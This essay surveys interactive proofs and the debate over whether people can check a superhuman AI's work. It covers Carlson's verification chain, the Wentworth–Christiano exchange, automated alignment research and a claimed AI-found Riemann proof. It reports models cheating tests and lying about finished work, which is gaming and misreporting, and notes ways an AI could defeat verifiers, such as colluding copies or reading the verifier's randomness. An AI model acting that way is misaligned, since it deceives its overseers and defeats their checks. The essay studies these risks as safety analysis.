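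One can write a Sudoku's rules and printed digits as a formula whose satisfying assignments are the solutions. If the grid has no solution, the number of satisfying assignments is zero. So even without a short certificate that no solution exists, a prover can claim that this count is zero and the verifier can check the claim by running a sum-check. They calculate modulo a prime larger than any possible count, so a wrong count can't leave the same remainder as the right one. For a formula with 100 variables and 400 conditions of three variables each, the verifier in Arora and Barak's version of the protocol accepts a false count with probability below 1 in 10²⁵.

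Polynomials help because they spread an error out. Two logical formulas with 100 variables can disagree on just one of about 10³⁰ assignments, and a verifier trying random assignments would almost certainly miss it. But two different polynomials of low degree (the highest total power in any term) disagree almost everywhere once the variables can take other values, such as 5 and 7. These values don't stand for "true" or "false", but the verifier can still calculate with them.

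This lets the verifier check some universal claims without trying the cases one by one. Suppose someone could write a formula that is true exactly when a given program produces a forbidden output on a given 100-bit input. Then the program never produces a forbidden output if and only if the formula has no satisfying assignment. If there were a single bad input, a million ordinary tests would almost certainly miss it, but a sum-check would almost certainly catch a prover who denied that it existed.

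The mate in 12 has a more complicated form: there is a move for White such that, for every reply by Black, there is a move for White, and so on until checkmate. To translate such a claim, the parties replace each "there is" with a sum over 0 and 1 and each "for every" with a product. Each product can double the degree of the polynomial, so after 50 of them the prover's messages could be too long to send. To keep the degree low, the parties replace every higher power of a variable with the variable itself, which doesn't change any value at 0 or 1 because 0² = 0 and 1² = 1. The verifier uses extra rounds to check that the prover has made these replacements correctly.

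Arora and Barak show that the number of extra rounds grows roughly as the square of the number of variables. If 1,000 variables were enough to encode the moves and rules of chess, the weaker player would need on the order of a million short rounds, which a computer could run, instead of 18 quadrillion lines. Afterwards the player would be convinced that the mate exists but might still not know how to answer a particular defence.

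Shamir (1992), in *IP = PSPACE*, used this method to prove that the classes IP and PSPACE are the same. IP contains the questions for which a "yes" answer has an interactive proof with a fast verifier. PSPACE contains the questions that a computer can answer, however long it takes, using memory that grows no faster than a fixed power of the input's length. PSPACE includes all of NP and coNP, and most researchers believe that it is much larger than either.

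The theorem surprised people in the field. In 1987 Fortnow and Michael Sipser had found evidence that interactive proofs might not even cover coNP, according to the Boston University lecture notes *IP = PSPACE*. Their evidence applied to a setting where the prover and verifier can consult an oracle, and the theorem can fail there.

### Two provers, and proofs that nobody reads

A verifier can check harder claims with two provers who can't communicate while they answer, like suspects questioned by police in separate rooms. The suspects may have agreed on a story, but neither hears the other's questions. According to Arora and Barak, the main advantage is that the verifier can prevent a prover from adapting each answer to everything asked so far, as a single prover could. The verifier sometimes puts the same question to the second prover and rejects if the answers differ, so each answer has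 to depend on that question alone. The provers then behave like a huge printed table in which the verifier looks up a few entries at random.

MIP is the class of questions that have interactive proofs with several provers. László Babai, Fortnow and Lund proved that it equals NEXP, which contains the questions whose "yes" answers have certificates of up to exponential length. For an input of 100 symbols, the certificate might have 2¹⁰⁰ symbols, which is too many to store, but a verifier with two provers could still check that it exists.

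The theorem allows the provers to agree on any strategy beforehand, so they could be two copies of the same AI model. Carlson points out that the philosopher Nick Bostrom had already suggested isolating several AI systems and comparing their answers. The theorem makes this idea precise, but it assumes the isolation, which engineers would have to provide. If the copies can signal to each other during the questioning, they count as one prover and the guarantee for two no longer applies.

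The table of answers led to a new kind of written proof. If an ordinary proof of a million lines contains one bad line, someone who reads ten lines at random will probably miss it. The PCP ("probabilistically checkable proof") theorem shows that one can rewrite any certificate for a question in NP so that a verifier needs to read only a fixed number of bits, however long the certificate is. As with polynomials, the rewriting spreads any error over the whole text. Walfish and Blumberg note in *Verifying computations without reexecuting them* that with later refinements three randomly chosen bits are enough. Each check has a fixed chance of exposing a false proof, and the verifier can repeat it to raise that chance.

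This directly answers Yampolskiy's remark that nobody could verify a proof a billion pages long. If the proof is formal, the prover can rewrite it so that the verifier can check it by reading only a sample of its bits. The time spent reading the proof then doesn't grow with its length. The verifier still has to read the statement of the theorem, and the prover must not be able to alter the text after learning which bits the verifier will read.

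Babai and three co-authors saw the practical use in 1991, writing that "a single reliable PC can monitor the operation of a herd of supercomputers" running unreliable software on untested hardware. For many years this was true only in theory. Walfish and Blumberg report that a straightforward use of the PCP theorem would have taken thousands of years and needed more bits of storage than there are atoms in the universe. They also describe later systems that were about a trillion times faster than the simplest versions.

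### Provers with a realistic amount of work

The early theorems limit the verifier's work but let the honest prover do any amount. This makes completeness less useful, since a real prover may not be able to compute the honest answers. MIT's notes give the prover's running time in Shamir's protocol as at least 2^(S log S) for a computation that uses S bits of memory. With base-2 logarithms, this equals S^S, so even 100 bits of memory would mean about 10²⁰⁰ steps, more than any superintelligence could carry out. A grandmaster who had found the mate by looking at a few hundred good lines would know that the claim was true but be unable to compute the prover's answers.

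*Delegating Computation: Interactive Proofs for Muggles* (Goldwasser, Kalai and Rothblum 2017, the full version of a 2008 paper) reduced the honest prover's work to a fixed power of the size of the original computation. The verifier's work grows only slightly faster than the length of the input, and soundness still holds against a cheating prover with unlimited computing power.

The protocol treats a computation as a circuit, a stack of layers in which each gate combines two values from the layer below. The prover states the output, which is a claim about the top layer. A sum-check turns this into a claim about the next layer down, and the parties repeat the process until they reach a claim about the input, which the verifier can check because it has the input. The number of rounds depends mainly on the number of layers. For a circuit with a trillion gates in 100 layers, it is about 100 times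 some power of 40, where 40 is roughly the base-2 logarithm of a trillion. The method therefore saves the most work on computations that many processors could do side by side, and little when each step has to wait for the one before.

A neural network suits the method quite well, since most of its computation is matrix multiplication, done layer by layer. One obstacle is that these networks normally use floating-point arithmetic, which rounds each result, while the protocols require exact numbers. *Sum-check protocol for approximate computations* (Bitan, DeStefano and colleagues) extends the sum-check to claims that a total is approximately right. The verifier sets a tolerance, and a prover whose claim is wrong by much more than that is unlikely to pass.

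With such a protocol, a bank's customer could confirm that the bank's published network refused the loan, without running the network themselves. This would not show that the refusal was right, because all these systems verify only that, in Walfish and Blumberg's words, "this program, when executed on this input, produces that output".

Newer systems often replace the conversation with a short written proof that anyone can check later. *A Survey of Interactive Verifiable Computing* (2025) traces their development from the sum-check. Many of these proofs are "arguments", which are sound only if the prover lacks the computing power to break the cryptography they rely on. That assumption is reasonable for a cloud computing company but less safe for a superhuman AI, especially after the NSA's call for newer encryption. The protocol of Goldwasser and colleagues does not need this assumption.

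### Conviction without knowledge

A mathematical proof usually teaches its reader something besides the truth of the theorem. Goldwasser, Micali and Rackoff (1989), in *The Knowledge Complexity of Interactive Proof Systems*, asked how much of this extra knowledge a proof has to convey. They defined zero-knowledge proofs, which convey nothing except that the claim is true.

*The Complexity of Zero Knowledge* (Vadhan 2007) uses locked boxes to present the standard example, which is about colouring a graph. The prover claims that red, green and blue are enough to colour the graph's points so that no line joins two points of the same colour. In each round, the prover takes a valid colouring and swaps the three colours at random, perhaps turning all the red points blue. The prover then locks each point's colour in a separate box and gives the verifier all the boxes. The verifier chooses one line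 at random, receives the keys to the boxes for its two endpoints and checks that the colours differ.

If no valid colouring exists, at least one line has the same colour at both ends, whatever colours the prover puts in the boxes. In a graph with 1,000 lines, each round therefore catches a lying prover with probability at least 1 in 1,000. After 20,000 rounds, the prover's chance of escaping detection is about 1 in 490 million.

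The verifier sees only two different colours in each round. Because the prover swaps the colours afresh every time, the verifier could have generated the pair itself by picking two different colours at random. The formal definition of zero-knowledge extends this idea to the whole conversation. It requires a fast program, the simulator, that works without the prover's help and produces transcripts that no fast test can distinguish from real ones. The verifier could therefore have worked out alone anything it can work out from the conversation, so it is no closer to finding a colouring.

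The verifier is convinced because it knows that it chose each line after the prover had locked the boxes. A recording of the session would not convince anyone else, since the verifier could have faked it. If a company or a government runs the test on behalf of the public, the public therefore has to trust that the verifier chose honestly.

Goldreich and colleagues proved that every question in NP has a zero-knowledge proof, provided that secure encryption exists. They showed this by translating any such question into one about colouring a graph. One question in NP is whether a statement has a formal proof of at most a million lines. A prover could therefore convince a mathematician that a famous conjecture has such a proof without revealing any of its ideas.

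On a computer, encryption takes the place of the boxes. Vadhan explains that the designer can make the boxes impossible to tamper with, even for a prover with unlimited computing power, or impossible to see into, even for a verifier with unlimited computing power. No scheme can do both. Someone checking a superhuman AI should choose the tamper-proof kind, because the AI couldn't cheat however powerful it was. The drawback is that a powerful verifier might break the encryption and see the colouring.

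Zero-knowledge proofs are the clearest counterexample to the claim that we cannot check what we cannot understand. In the earlier examples, the verifier may have gained some understanding of the answer. In a zero-knowledge proof, the theorem rules out any understanding beyond what the verifier could have worked out alone. The verifier still has to understand the claim, the procedure and the argument showing that lying provers rarely pass. This is much less than understanding why the claim is true, and it does not increase as the prover becomes more advanced.

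### Carlson's proposal for AI

Kristen Carlson, of Beth Israel Deaconess Medical Center and Harvard Medical School, applied these ideas to AI safety in a paper for which Yampolskiy was the academic editor. Carlson objects that Yampolskiy discussed the limited accuracy of probabilistic proofs without mentioning that the error can be made as small as one likes, and that he left out interactive proofs. Carlson also responds to his argument that nobody can predict a smarter agent. Interactive proofs assume that the prover is smarter than the verifier, yet they still allow conclusions about whole classes of behaviour, with a known probability of error.

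Under the plan, people verify the first generation of artificial general intelligence (AI that can do any intellectual task), that generation verifies the next, more powerful one, and so on. At each step, someone has to choose a property to prove, represent it in a suitable form and find an interactive proof for it.

Carlson's main representation assigns prime numbers to the parts of the system that controls an AI's behaviour. These parts are basic rules, or axioms, and ways of combining them. Each has its own prime, and a behaviour's number is the product of the primes that went into it. In the paper's example, a simple robot has 14 components, numbered with the primes from 2 to 43. The question "Is task ethical?" is 31, and the path that leads to it is 2 × 3 × 3 × 31 = 558. Since a number splits into primes in only one way, anyone can confirm that the path includes the ethical test by checking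 that 558 is divisible by 31.

The arithmetic is sound, but very little about safety follows from it. Because 558 is divisible by 31, we know that the robot consulted the component labelled "Is task ethical?", but not whether that component gives good answers. Multiplication also loses the order of the steps. "Action" has the number 7, so the product is 31 × 7 = 217 whether the robot asks if a task is ethical before or after acting. Carlson notes this and considers it irrelevant for testing whether a number is prime, but the order can be crucial for safety.

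Testing for primes doesn't separate safe behaviour from unsafe behaviour either. Carlson treats permitted behaviours as composite numbers (products of smaller primes) and forbidden ones as numbers that share no factor with the robot's list. But 2,491 fits both definitions, because it is 47 × 53 and neither factor is on the list. The verifier can discover this quickly by dividing by the 14 primes on the list, without interacting with a powerful prover.

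Another difficulty is that several of Carlson's procedures test randomly chosen behaviours, and random tests can miss rare dangers. A system that is dangerous in one case in a million will pass 1,000 random tests about 99.9% of the time. In the wallet test, the error shrinks quickly because every round catches a liar half the time, but a random test of behaviour has no such fixed chance of catching a dangerous system. To get the same rapid decrease, one would have to express the whole claim as a polynomial and run a sum-check on it, which requires a formula for "dangerous".

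Carlson uses polynomials in a forgery test to detect whether an AI has altered its ethical rules. The verifier picks random numbers, and the prover evaluates two polynomials at those numbers, one representing a trusted copy of the rules and the other representing the copy that the AI presents. The verifier accepts if the results are equal. In the test as described, a dishonest prover can pass by reporting the same value for both polynomials. The test works if the verifier evaluates the polynomials itself, which is feasible for the restricted type of program that Carlson considers.

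The largest gap, which Carlson acknowledges, is that the field has no precise definition of safety. Carlson therefore calls the result a "weak proof", and also grants that people cannot yet, in general, describe ethical axioms precisely. Carlson suggests that value alignment comes down to voluntary transactions without fraud, but "voluntary" and "fraud" would also need formal definitions. More rounds make the verifier less likely to accept a false formal claim, but they don't reduce the risk that the claim is the wrong one, and every later generation in the chain would inherit that mistake.

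Carlson concludes that the methods are "necessary but not sufficient" for human safety. The paper doesn't establish that they are necessary, but it makes a good case that Yampolskiy should have considered them, since they were invented for verifiers with limited intelligence.

### What the verifier must still have

All of these procedures need a formally stated claim. In the graph example, the definition of a graph determines what counts as a difference. For a delegated computation, the verifier has to know the program, the input (or at least a short digital fingerprint of it) and the supposed output. The verifier cannot turn a claim such as "this plan is wise" into a polynomial.

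The verifier also needs random numbers that stay private until the prover has committed to an answer. They can become public afterwards, as they do in the sum-check. Arora and Barak present a theorem that any interactive proof can be converted, with two extra messages, into one where the verifier announces every coin toss. Ordinary computers usually take their "random" numbers from a program that stretches a short secret seed into a long sequence, which Carlson recognises as a weakness that a prover might exploit. A prover with unlimited computing power could work out the seed from the first numbers and predict the rest, so the full guarantee requires a physical source of randomness. An AI that had broken into the verifier's computer could read the numbers directly.

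Interactive proofs also need a sufficiently powerful prover. In the known protocol for showing that a formula has no satisfying assignment, the prover must be able to count satisfying assignments, which seems to be much harder than deciding whether any exist. Arora and Barak list whether a weaker prover would suffice as an open problem. A superhuman AI might therefore know that an answer is right and still be unable to prove it interactively. It might also decline to try, and soundness, which protects the verifier from false claims, doesn't prevent that. So a verifier who accepts only proven answers will sometimes reject correct ones.

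The verifier must do the last check itself. In the sum-check, this means computing the single value f(5, 7), because a verifier who asked the prover for it would have no protection. This is easy when f is a written formula. But if f stood for a person's verdicts on yes-or-no cases, nobody could say what the verdict would be at x = 5 and y = 7, and the theorems can fail with an oracle of that kind.

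## The objection that many things are hard to check

Interactive proofs need a formal claim, and most of what people want from an AI doesn't come in that form. Some alignment researchers, who work on making AI systems pursue the goals people intend, object more broadly. They think checking work looks easier than producing it mainly because people keep citing problems where it is.

### Halting programs and semiprimes

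John Wentworth, one of these researchers, argued this in a short post, *Verification Is Not Easier Than Generation In General*. People who know about P and NP tend to think of problems like solving equations or guessing passwords. Those problems are in NP, so their answers are easy to check by definition. According to Wentworth, they show only that checking is easier than producing "among problems for which verification is easy".

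Wentworth's counterexample is the halting problem. Writing a program that halts is easy, such as one that prints "hello" and stops, but no method can decide for every program whether it halts. If a program does halt, running it will eventually show that, but someone who has waited a year can't tell from the wait alone whether it will stop tomorrow or never.

A reply to the post offers semiprimes, products of exactly two primes, as a better example. Anyone can make one by multiplying two primes, as in 89 × 97 = 8,633. Someone who receives only the number has to work out whether it is a semiprime. For example, 8,671 looks similar but is the product of three primes, 13 × 23 × 29. For large numbers, nobody has published a way to check this that is much faster than factoring. The company RSA made the semiprime RSA-260 with one multiplication.

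In both examples the producer can choose an easy case, while the checker has to deal with whatever arrives.

### Sending it back

Paul Christiano, another alignment researcher, replied in the comments on the post that the intuition comes from everyday work, not from NP. Reviewing a paper takes less effort than writing one, investigators often catch fraud with a small fraction of the effort that went into it, and people can tell that software is useful to them without being able to write it.

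He thought the halting example showed only that borderline cases are hard to judge. Suppose a buyer asks for a pile of sand more than six inches tall. A 12-inch pile is easy to make and recognise. Judging a pile of 6.0000001 inches would require very precise instruments and an agreed meaning of "tall", but the buyer can avoid the problem by asking for a taller pile. Similarly, a buyer who asks for a program that halts might receive one that searches for a contradiction in the standard axioms of arithmetic and stops if it finds one. The buyer can ask for another program without settling the foundations of mathematics.

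A checker's job is much easier if it only has to recognise some good answers. A verifier that accepts only programs without loops or recursion (parts that call themselves) will reject many programs that halt, but will never accept one that runs forever. It is sound but incomplete. Another participant pointed out that many websites work this way. They have users post in a simpler format, such as Markdown, instead of raw HTML, the language of web pages. It is hard to tell whether a piece of HTML is harmless, and much harder to write anything harmful in the simpler format.

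The drawback is that the buyer has to do without anything that isn't clearly good. Programs without loops, for example, are easier to check, but they can't process a list of unknown length. If every plan that would achieve some goal is hard to judge, a buyer who rejects unclear plans will end up with none.

Wentworth worried instead that a dishonest producer will look for answers that seem clearly good but aren't, so the buyer has no reason to send them back. He also argued that checking is easy in Christiano's everyday examples only because the checker is allowed to miss things. If missing an error in a paper carried a death sentence, almost nobody would feel competent to review one. It is also easier to write secure software than to verify that a given program is secure.

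Christiano agreed about arbitrary software, but replied that if errors were punishable by death, nobody would be competent to write papers either. On fraud, he said that delegating work to AI requires only a "meaningful probability of being caught".

Whether imperfect checking is enough depends on how many times a cheat has to succeed. If an auditor catches each fraud 30% of the time, someone who needs to get away with ten frauds has about a 3% chance, while an AI that needs to get away with only one has a 70% chance.

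### Finding one flaw and ruling out the rest

Christiano thinks security is hard to verify because an attacker can hide a flaw in one place while the defender has to look everywhere. He proposed again using the difference between producing work and checking it, this time for reports of flaws. It is very hard to tell whether code has a security hole, but usually easy to confirm a correct report of one. People could therefore have other AI systems search for flaws, and check only the flaws those systems report. He challenged his critics to produce software with a vulnerability that is hard to confirm even after someone has pointed it out.

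Wentworth thought the lack of such examples was very weak evidence, since people would have trouble recognising one. He suggested looking at obfuscated code contests and jury trials. He took jury trials to be unreliable, perhaps because jurors often can't follow a lawyer who points out a real flaw in the other side's case. Another participant doubted this explanation, because juries may also go wrong when courts explain the rules badly or jurors ignore them.

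Christiano replied that one could look for flaws that take ten or a hundred hours to confirm, as well as ones that nobody could ever confirm. Software also allows an independent test, because someone who can't explain a vulnerability to a sceptic can still demonstrate it by breaking in. Christiano had looked at some results of a contest in which programmers hide malicious behaviour in innocent-looking code, and found that laypeople could recognise the tricks fairly quickly once someone had pointed them out. This is reasonable evidence about flaws that people hide in small programs, but weaker evidence about what a superhuman programmer could hide in a large one.

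A later commenter raised a difficulty that remains even if Christiano is right about every individual flaw. An AI reports a problem, programmers fix it, and the AI looks again. The programmers want this to end with the AI reporting that the code does exactly what they want, but confirming each flaw along the way doesn't give them reason to believe that final report.

For example, in 1879 Alfred Kempe published a proof that four colours are enough for any map, and mathematicians accepted it for 11 years, until Percy Heawood found a map on which Kempe's method failed. Heawood's objection was much easier to confirm than to find, as Christiano would expect. But the proof was already wrong during those 11 years, when nobody had an objection to confirm.

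When a critic reports no flaw, that is evidence that there is none only to the extent that the critic would have found one. Suppose a program has a 20% chance of containing a serious flaw, and an AI critic finds such flaws 90% of the time. If the critic reports nothing, the chance of a flaw falls to about 2.4%. That risk would be acceptable in a photo-editing app, but not in a system whose first serious failure could be irreversible. Adding a second critic helps less if it tends to miss the same flaws. Nobody has a theorem that limits the chance of a missed flaw for AI critics, as there is for the sum-check. Debate between two AI systems is also vulnerable to obfuscated arguments, in which neither debater can find the faulty step.

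### Allowing any proof system

One commenter defended the intuition by arguing that checking is never harder than producing if the verifier may use any sound and complete proof system. A proof system is a set of rules for what counts as a proof and how to check it, and each question in a class like NP can have many. Producing may still be easier than checking under one particular system.

Let A be a method that finds a proof whenever one exists and reports failure otherwise. We can then define a new proof system in which every proof is a blank page and the verifier checks each claim by running A. This system accepts exactly the true claims, and checking takes no more work than running A. For semiprimes, A could be a factoring program, so the verifier would check a claim by factoring the number.

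The argument is correct, but it does not help a weak verifier, who would have to do all the prover's work. People checking a superhuman AI have neither its methods nor its speed. In the argument, "producing" also means answering the question for any input, which the maker of a semiprime never has to do. The argument does not apply to the halting problem, because no method A exists for it.

If the producer's method is simple, a verifier might instead run it and see whether the same answer comes out. This fails when the producer makes random choices. If the producer used 100 random bits to pick the two primes, the verifier might have to try 2¹⁰⁰ possibilities.

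A certificate makes semiprimes easy to check, because the producer can supply the two primes. The table shows how much difference a certificate makes for three kinds of claim.

| Claim | Making a true example | Checking without a certificate | Checking with a certificate |
|---|---|---|---|
| This number is a semiprime | Multiply two primes | Factor the number | Multiply the two factors and test that both are prime |
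| This program halts | Write one without loops | No method works for every program | Check a formal proof that it halts |
| This text has no hidden message | Write an ordinary text | Search for every possible code | Nobody knows a short certificate |

### Goods, contractors and refrigerators

In a later post, *My AI Model Delta Compared To Christiano* (2024), Wentworth argued that people are bad at checking even ordinary purchases. He expected that if he thoroughly researched a random object in his house, such as a keyboard or a refrigerator, he would find flaws that made his life worse and would have been worth the cost of fixing. He hadn't noticed them when he bought it, so the manufacturer had no incentive to fix them. In the discussion, his example was a desk and chair that make him hold his neck at a bad angle. The pain comes much later, and finding the cause takes some work.

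Contracted software has the same problem. Suppose a contractor delivers a large C program, and the buyer wants to know whether it does what they want and whether it has security holes. Wentworth says that formal verification tools are supposed to answer both questions, but that specifying precisely what one wants is often as much work as writing the code. A security expert would also distrust the assumptions built into the tool.

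Sometimes even knowing the outcome isn't enough to check a piece of work. Wentworth imagines a product that works only if all 100 workers do their parts correctly. When the product fails, the worker who built one backup component still can't tell whether that component was faulty.

He concludes that most real-world problems are outside NP. To show that a particular refrigerator is the best for him by his long-term values, he would need a formula for those values, and he has no idea how to write one. If an AI gave him a mathematical proof about the refrigerator, he couldn't tell whether its assumptions about his values were right.

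A commenter replied that this has little to do with complexity classes. Nobody can state the problem of choosing a refrigerator exactly or describe even a slow way to solve it. People can do both for the problem of counting the assignments that satisfy a formula, even though it is probably outside NP too.

This correction matters because a weak verifier can check that count with the sum-check protocol. A commenter on Wentworth's earlier post suggested that "this plan contains no hidden world-ending message" resembles a coNP claim, and that recognising the first half of a strategy to take over the world might be closer to PSPACE. Every question in both classes has an interactive proof, so the complexity of these claims would not prevent a weak verifier from checking them, given a sufficiently powerful prover. But the verifier can't start, because nobody has a formula for "world-ending message"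 or "take over the world".

### Easier to check and easy to check

A commenter who shares Christiano's outlook objected that Wentworth argues against the claim that checking is easy, when the actual claim is that checking is easier than producing. On this view, a refrigerator's hidden flaws matter only if building a better one from scratch would be easier than noticing them. Another commenter said they can tell that a water bottle is watertight without knowing how to make one.

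These replies explain why people gain so much from delegating work, but they don't show that a superhuman AI's work is safe to use. If producing an answer would take people a thousand years and checking it would take them a hundred, checking would be ten times faster but still impractical. Wentworth's argument requires only one property that is necessary for survival and hard to check. His candidates include whether a system is strategically deceiving people, whether it builds another AI, and whether its idea of "human" extends to new situations as ours does. A critic answered that developers can detect some forms of deception, and could then stop using a training process that produces deceptive systems or study the simple cases to learn about the harder ones. Wentworth thinks there is a significant probability that people will successfully delegate most alignment work to AI, although he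 doesn't expect this to be the usual result.

A buyer who can send back unclear programs no longer needs a method that judges every program. But however many programs the buyer can choose from, "this program is secure" is still a universal claim, covering every input that an attacker might try. The claim that a neural network never does harm also covers every possible input.

The producer's honesty matters for some checks and not for others. Anyone can check the factors of a semiprime by multiplying them, no matter who supplied them. But a code reviewer usually looks where honest programmers make mistakes, and someone hiding a back door will put it somewhere else. Everyday experience of checking work comes mostly from cases where the producer wasn't trying to fool the checker, so it is a poor guide to how well people could check an AI that was trying to fool them.

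### Plans that act on the world

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), made a more sweeping claim in *AGI Ruin* (2022), his list of reasons to expect advanced AI to be lethal. He argues that a powerful AI searches through options people would never consider, and that its outputs affect a world people only partly understand. He concludes that people "cannot inspect an AGI's output to determine whether the consequences will be good". He compares them to someone in the thirteenth century who sees a correct design for an air conditioner. That person wouldn't know why the air comes out cold, because the design relies on physical laws that nobody had discovered.

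Yudkowsky is mainly concerned with "pivotal acts", single actions large enough to end the danger from AI. He argues that if people can't already perform such an act, the AI's plan for it must depend on facts they don't know, so they couldn't work out everything the plan would do. He adds that if people could foresee all the results of an AI's plan, the AI would have to be much weaker than they are in that field.

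Christiano replied in *Where I agree and disagree with Eliezer* that the claim was "probably wrong and clearly overconfident". He wrote that checking research and development is much easier than producing it in virtually every domain. He also rejected the idea that safety requires a pivotal act. He argued that AI systems could reduce the danger by contributing to alignment research or by demonstrating convincingly how dangerous other systems are, and that no single contribution would have to be decisive.

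The air conditioner example supports both of them. Its thirteenth-century owner could check that it worked by switching it on, without understanding it. But for decades, many real air conditioners and refrigerators contained chlorofluorocarbons, gases that damage the ozone layer. Every buyer could feel the cold, but nobody knew about the damage until chemists worked it out in the 1970s.

Engineers usually check a design by building and testing it, so Christiano's evidence is strongest where a failed test does little harm. In the same post, he accepts that some of the most important questions about AI will depend unusually heavily on careful reasoning, because companies can build valuable products without solving alignment. He also says that easy checking isn't part of his central hopes for alignment. Yudkowsky's claim is most convincing for large, irreversible plans that nobody can try out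 on a small scale, and much less convincing for an output like a proof, which people can check before they use it.

### Wei's verifier's law

In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei tries to describe which tasks are easy to check. He puts Sudoku at the easy end. Adding two 900-digit numbers is in the middle, since checking the sum takes about as much work as computing it. At the hard end, checking every fact in an essay can take longer than writing it. Similarly, anyone can propose a diet of bison and broccoli in a second, but finding out whether it is good for people would take years.

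Wei proposes a "verifier's law", which holds that the ease of training an AI to do a task is proportional to how verifiable the task is. Wei lists five conditions that make a task verifiable: people agree on what a good answer is, checking an answer takes seconds, many answers can be checked at once, the result of a check closely tracks the answer's quality, and answers are easy to rank from better to worse. Training works by trying many answers and reinforcing the good ones, so a fast and accurate check lets a system learn more. Wei predicts that AI will solve every solvable task that is easy to verify.

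If this is right, AI's successes are a selected group too. Wei notes that nearly all popular AI benchmarks of the past ten years meet the first four conditions. A system's record on these benchmarks is therefore weak evidence of how well it does tasks that lack a good check, which is where people would most need to rely on its record.

People can make some tasks easier to check by preparing in advance. An answer key makes it trivial to mark a mathematics competition, and a good set of test cases can replace a tedious reading of someone's code. But the tests cover only what their author thought of. Wei says that any layperson can quickly verify that a website like Instagram is working, although writing it takes a team of engineers years. A layperson can quickly check that photos load and messages send, but not whether the site has the kind of security holes Wentworth asks about.

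### Judging alignment research

Alignment research may itself be hard to check. This matters because a leading proposal is to have AI systems do most of this research. Each generation of AI would help produce the evidence that the next is safe, as in Carlson's chain, but with ordinary research instead of interactive proofs.

In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, written for the UK AI Security Institute, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues (2026) argue that this plan could fail even if the AIs doing the research aren't "scheming", meaning covertly pursuing a hidden goal. The research has to end in an overall safety assessment, an estimate of the probability that the next system isn't scheming. If the assessment is wrong but convincing, a company could release a dangerous system in good faith.

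They distinguish "crisp" tasks, which have clear criteria for success, from "fuzzy" ones, which don't. Some fuzzy tasks are easy to judge. People can't define exactly what a bus looks like, but they can tell whether a picture contains one. The difficult fuzzy tasks are those where human judgement is systematically wrong, such as deciding how much an experiment on a weak, safe model reveals about a much more capable one. Researchers can't test this directly, because that would mean releasing a possibly dangerous system to see what it does.

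Human researchers make mistakes on such tasks too. Nineteenth-century physicists widely believed in the aether, a substance supposed to carry light waves, until experiments and a better theory forced them to give it up. Bowkis and colleagues think alignment researchers can't count on this kind of correction, because the experiment that exposes the error might be the release of a misaligned system.

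They also expect errors to be harder to spot when AIs do the research. Training on human approval removes the mistakes that reviewers notice and leaves the ones they don't. Some mistakes will look strange to people. An AI might name a file "scheming_test.py", revealing the test's purpose to the model being tested. AI systems can also produce more papers than people have time to review, and may use arguments that people can't follow. These reasons are plausible, but they don't measure how many errors reviewers would miss. The paper cites the companies' own figures showing that current systems can be dishonest about their work. On impossible coding tasks, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time by default, and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 lied about having finished in 29% of samples.

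Correct papers can also add up to a wrong conclusion. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten papers that each provide evidence that a new system isn't scheming, but all depend on the same theory of how AI systems behave. As an illustration, suppose a safe system always passes a certain kind of test and a scheming one passes half the time. If ten tests are independent, a scheming system passes them all with probability 1 in 1,024, so ten passes should lower the estimated chance of scheming from 50% to about 0.1%. But if there is a 10% chance that the shared theory is false, and a scheming system would pass every test in that case, ten passes only lower the estimate to about 9%.

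Repeated runs of Freivalds' test are independent because each uses new coin tosses, but nobody can make ten research papers independent in the same way, especially if copies of one AI model wrote them all. The paper adds that existing methods for splitting a hard question into easier ones, including debate, have no good way to recombine answers whose errors are correlated. Splitting could still help if people can judge the parts more reliably than the whole, but nobody knows how often that is true of alignment research.

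AI systems already do well on the parts of alignment research where results can be scored. *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures* (2026) covers ten failures that public benchmarks or automated audits can measure. According to the paper, these measures are only proxies for how a system behaves in real use, and the results may not carry over to open-ended research that is hard to supervise. The experiments didn't test whether the improvements survive extensive further training on other tasks.

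Bowkis and colleagues suggest studying the harder parts with questions that experts can judge but non-experts can't. Researchers could give non-experts different kinds of AI help and compare their answers with the experts' to see which kind improves the non-experts' judgement.

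## Certainty without understanding: the Riemann hypothesis proof

Mathematics is a good place to ask whether people can be sure of a result that nobody understands, because it has an exact standard of success that the fuzzy parts of alignment research lack. The question became practical on 20 November 2026, when Levent Alpöge, a number theorist at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with Claude and could not fully explain.

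In 1859 Bernhard Riemann proposed a hypothesis about the zeta function, a function of complex numbers that encodes how the primes are distributed. (A complex number has the form a + bi, where i is the square root of −1 and a is the real part.) The function equals zero at −2, −4, −6 and so on, and mathematicians call these zeros trivial. Riemann conjectured that every other zero has real part 1/2. If he was right, this gives the best possible bound on how far the number of primes up to a given size can stray from its expected value.

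### A proof without a paper

Alpöge published a four-page note and an archive of code rather than a paper. The code is in Lean, a language for writing mathematical proofs that a computer can check. According to *A Claimed Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Maier, 2026), the archive has 175,187 files, about 17 million lines, some 819,000 theorems and lemmas, and no comments. It ends in five theorems. One is the Riemann hypothesis, and the other four extend it to Dirichlet L-functions, relatives of the zeta function that describe the primes in sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15.

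The note only outlines the argument, which is based on Stepanov's method for proving an analogue of the hypothesis for curves over finite number systems. That method uses polynomials that have the same zero many times, as (x − 1)³ has the zero 1 three times. Whole numbers have nothing obviously similar. Claude suggested imitating the repetition with a chain of "theta lifts", which carry functions from one symmetric setting to another. The chain would grow as the square root of the length of a sum over primes, so a sum of length one million would need on the order of a thousand links. In *Claude and Levent Alpöge Prove the Riemann Hypothesis*, Mowshowitz (2026) quotes Alpöge, who wrote that he guided Claude to the right setting but that it then "far outpaced me near the finish line". Maier reports that he had not yet mastered large parts of the argument, and that nobody could explain it from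 end to end.

Alpöge's note also mentioned a prose version of more than 250,000 pages, which he considered too unreadable to publish. *« C’était une blague »* (Imperatrice, 2026) reports that he apologised three days later and said the number was a joke. *Human Mathematicians Can’t Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) gives the real length as 60,000 pages. At 500 words a page, that would take about a year of 40-hour weeks to read at ordinary speed, and number theory takes longer.

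### What Lean's kernel checks

Lean grew out of a debugging program by the computer scientist Leonardo de Moura, who released it as open-source code in 2013. In 2021 the mathematician Peter Scholze asked Lean's users to check a complicated new proof, and they confirmed the result, according to the Simons Foundation's *From Trust to Verification* (2026).

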